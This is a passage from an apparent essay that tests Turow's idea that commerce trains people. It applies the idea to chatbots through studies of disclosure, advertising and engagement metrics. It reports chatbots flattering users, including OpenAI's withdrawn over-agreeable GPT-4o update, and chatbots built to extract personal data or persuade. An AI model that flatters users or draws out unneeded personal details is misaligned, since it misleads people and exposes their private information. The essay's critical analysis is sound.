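| Advisers that are always wrong | Mostly not, since trust was high at the start | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, since fewer followed a bad adviser after feedback | Not measured |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Not measured | Not measured | Partly, since OpenAI explains uploaded lists mainly to advertisers | Not measured | Not measured |
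| Chatbots built to extract or persuade | No clear growth in the longer persuasion studies | Not measured | Yes, where researchers hid the aim | Slightly, since fewer kept a book after learning it was sponsored | Not measured |

The evidence that individuals change is strongest for consent boxes and among the weakest for shops, where Turow found the idea. The last column, which matters most for Turow's claim that shopping trains people for the rest of life, is nearly empty.

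### Is the comparison unfair to chatbots?

Chatbot users choose to speak, whereas shoppers don't choose to pass a beacon. That difference is a good defence of chatbots as far as the first message goes, but after that the system can influence what people say. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) lists several things that can increase disclosure, often without people being aware of it, including a sense of anonymity, a non-judgemental manner and apparent empathy. The people who told Zhan's chatbots their age and country had also chosen to talk. Someone who mentions a pregnancy to get advice has not thereby chosen every later use of that information.

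Chatbots also give people real help. Marwick says early results from her institute's research show people turning to chatbots at three in the morning, when they can't call anyone and may have no therapist or health insurance. Others find it easier to admit something embarrassing when no person is there. A woman who learns in time not to take ibuprofen gains far more than a shopper who gets a coupon. But Jackson's pupils learned arithmetic and learned to wait at the same time. A benefit can make a hidden lesson worth accepting, but it doesn't rule one out. Some of the help may also be smaller than it feels. Luettgau and colleagues found that following GPT-4o's personal advice did not improve people's well-being.

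Users can also delete what they have disclosed, or pay to avoid ads. These options are real advantages over a beacon that a shopper doesn't know about, but they have limits. A deleted ChatGPT conversation can leave a saved memory behind, and paying for Plus doesn't turn off training. About 70% of the people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues used the free version. Deletion also doesn't change the habit of disclosing, so someone who clears her history every month may still type more than she needs to the next day.

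The best-supported objection is that errors teach people to be sceptical. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people warier of a bad adviser, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent users seemed to allow for flattery. So the second lesson is far from inevitable where mistakes show up quickly. But if the chatbot wrongly approves the ibuprofen and the woman notices no ill effect, she gets no such feedback.

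### Can there be a curriculum without a teacher?

In Turow's essay, the retail industry is the obvious teacher. A chatbot company may not plan to teach anything. Martin's definition allows for unplanned lessons, but it doesn't explain why one would serve the company's interests so well.

Product measures could explain it. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot, one of which ends more replies with a question. If 1% more users of that version come back the following week, the company keeps it. Twenty such changes would increase return visits by about 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). Some of the added questions would also prompt people to talk about their health or their marriage, although nobody at the company had decided to collect such details.

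Something similar has happened with flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company presumably didn't intend to teach people that they were always right. But people in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot than to a critical one, so a company that judged its chatbot only by return visits could end up favouring flattery unintentionally.

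The donated histories fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations in which users followed ChatGPT's suggestions became longer after GPT-4o's release. The suggestions may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have contained more suggestions. The histories also can't show which measures OpenAI used to decide how ChatGPT should behave.

Return visits can also reward good qualities. People go back to a chatbot that fixes their code, and a company that ignored this would probably make a worse product. The problem arises when people return as reliably after a pleasant wrong answer as after a correct one, or return more often when the chatbot asks for information it doesn't need. A company could check for this by also measuring whether each version's advice turned out to be right and how much unnecessary personal information it drew out.

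If the lesson comes from a measure, there may be no executive's remark about frogs to expose, so Turow's remedy of naming and shaming needs a different target. It would make more sense to ask companies which results they use to decide whether to keep a change. If a company found that its follow-up questions were drawing out unnecessary medical details, and kept the questions because people came back more often, it could no longer call the lesson an accident.
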